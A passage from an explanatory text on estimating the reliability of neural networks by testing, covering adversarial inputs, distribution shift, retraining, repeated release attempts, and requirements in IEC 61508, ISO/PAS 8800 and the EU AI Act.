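Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues based the weights in their experiments on the sizes of the benchmark datasets, so the overall scores don't describe real use. Their method also assumes that each task starts in a new session. An agent that keeps notes or edits the same files can carry one mistake into many later tasks. They say that such systems need a different model.

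### Attackers have no fixed profile

An operational profile describes inputs that arrive regardless of where the network fails, but an attacker looks for failures first and then chooses inputs that cause them. Someone who finds one image that gets past a filter can submit it a thousand times, even if only one ordinary image in a million would get past. Zhao and colleagues limit operational adversarial examples to natural changes because attackers' behaviour is hard to predict with a distribution over inputs.

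A small number of attacks can cause most of a network's failures. Suppose a network fails on one ordinary input in 10,000, and one input in 1,000 is a successful attack. The overall failure rate is then about 0.0011, eleven times the rate without attacks. A tester can't estimate the share of attacks from past records, because it may jump when someone publishes a new attack or attackers have more to gain. Proofs of local robustness help, but only for small changes to the images they cover.

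### New conditions and new versions

The inputs in ordinary use also change. If only their proportions change, the tester can reuse old results by reweighting them, as in the example of signs by day and at night. This doesn't work for inputs that were missing from the old sample. In Li and colleagues' experiments, reducing the resolution of ImageNet photographs lowered the accuracy of VGG-19 from 72.7% to 63.3%. An estimate from the original photographs would have been precise, but it would have overstated accuracy on the low-resolution ones by more than nine percentage points.

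If a developer retrains the network on the images it got wrong, its success on those same images is weak evidence of how it will handle others. A fair estimate of its reliability therefore needs a new random sample.

Repeated attempts cause a further problem. Suppose a developer tests each new version on 2,995 fresh images and releases the first one that passes them all. If every version has a true failure probability of 0.001, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is

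$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The safety case should therefore record the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

### Standards and the EU AI Act

Some safety standards for conventional systems set numerical limits on the probability of failure. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels of integrity. For systems that are rarely called on to act, the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand must be below 0.1 at the lowest level and below 0.0001 at the highest. By the earlier calculation, showing that a system meets the highest level's limit would take 29,956 tests without a failure, though the limit applies to the whole safety function, including its hardware.

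Dong and colleagues wrote that existing safety standards could not be applied to systems with learned components and were being revised. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, followed in 2024. It calls for developers to support their claims with a safety argument, but does not set one acceptable failure rate for all networks.

The EU's AI Act doesn't set a numerical reliability target. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance to suit the intended purpose. The test data must be sufficiently representative and reflect the setting in which people will use the system, which is close to requiring an operational profile. The Act also lists adversarial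 examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. Providers can support the stated accuracy with a random sample from ordinary use, but they need separate attack tests for adversarial examples.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
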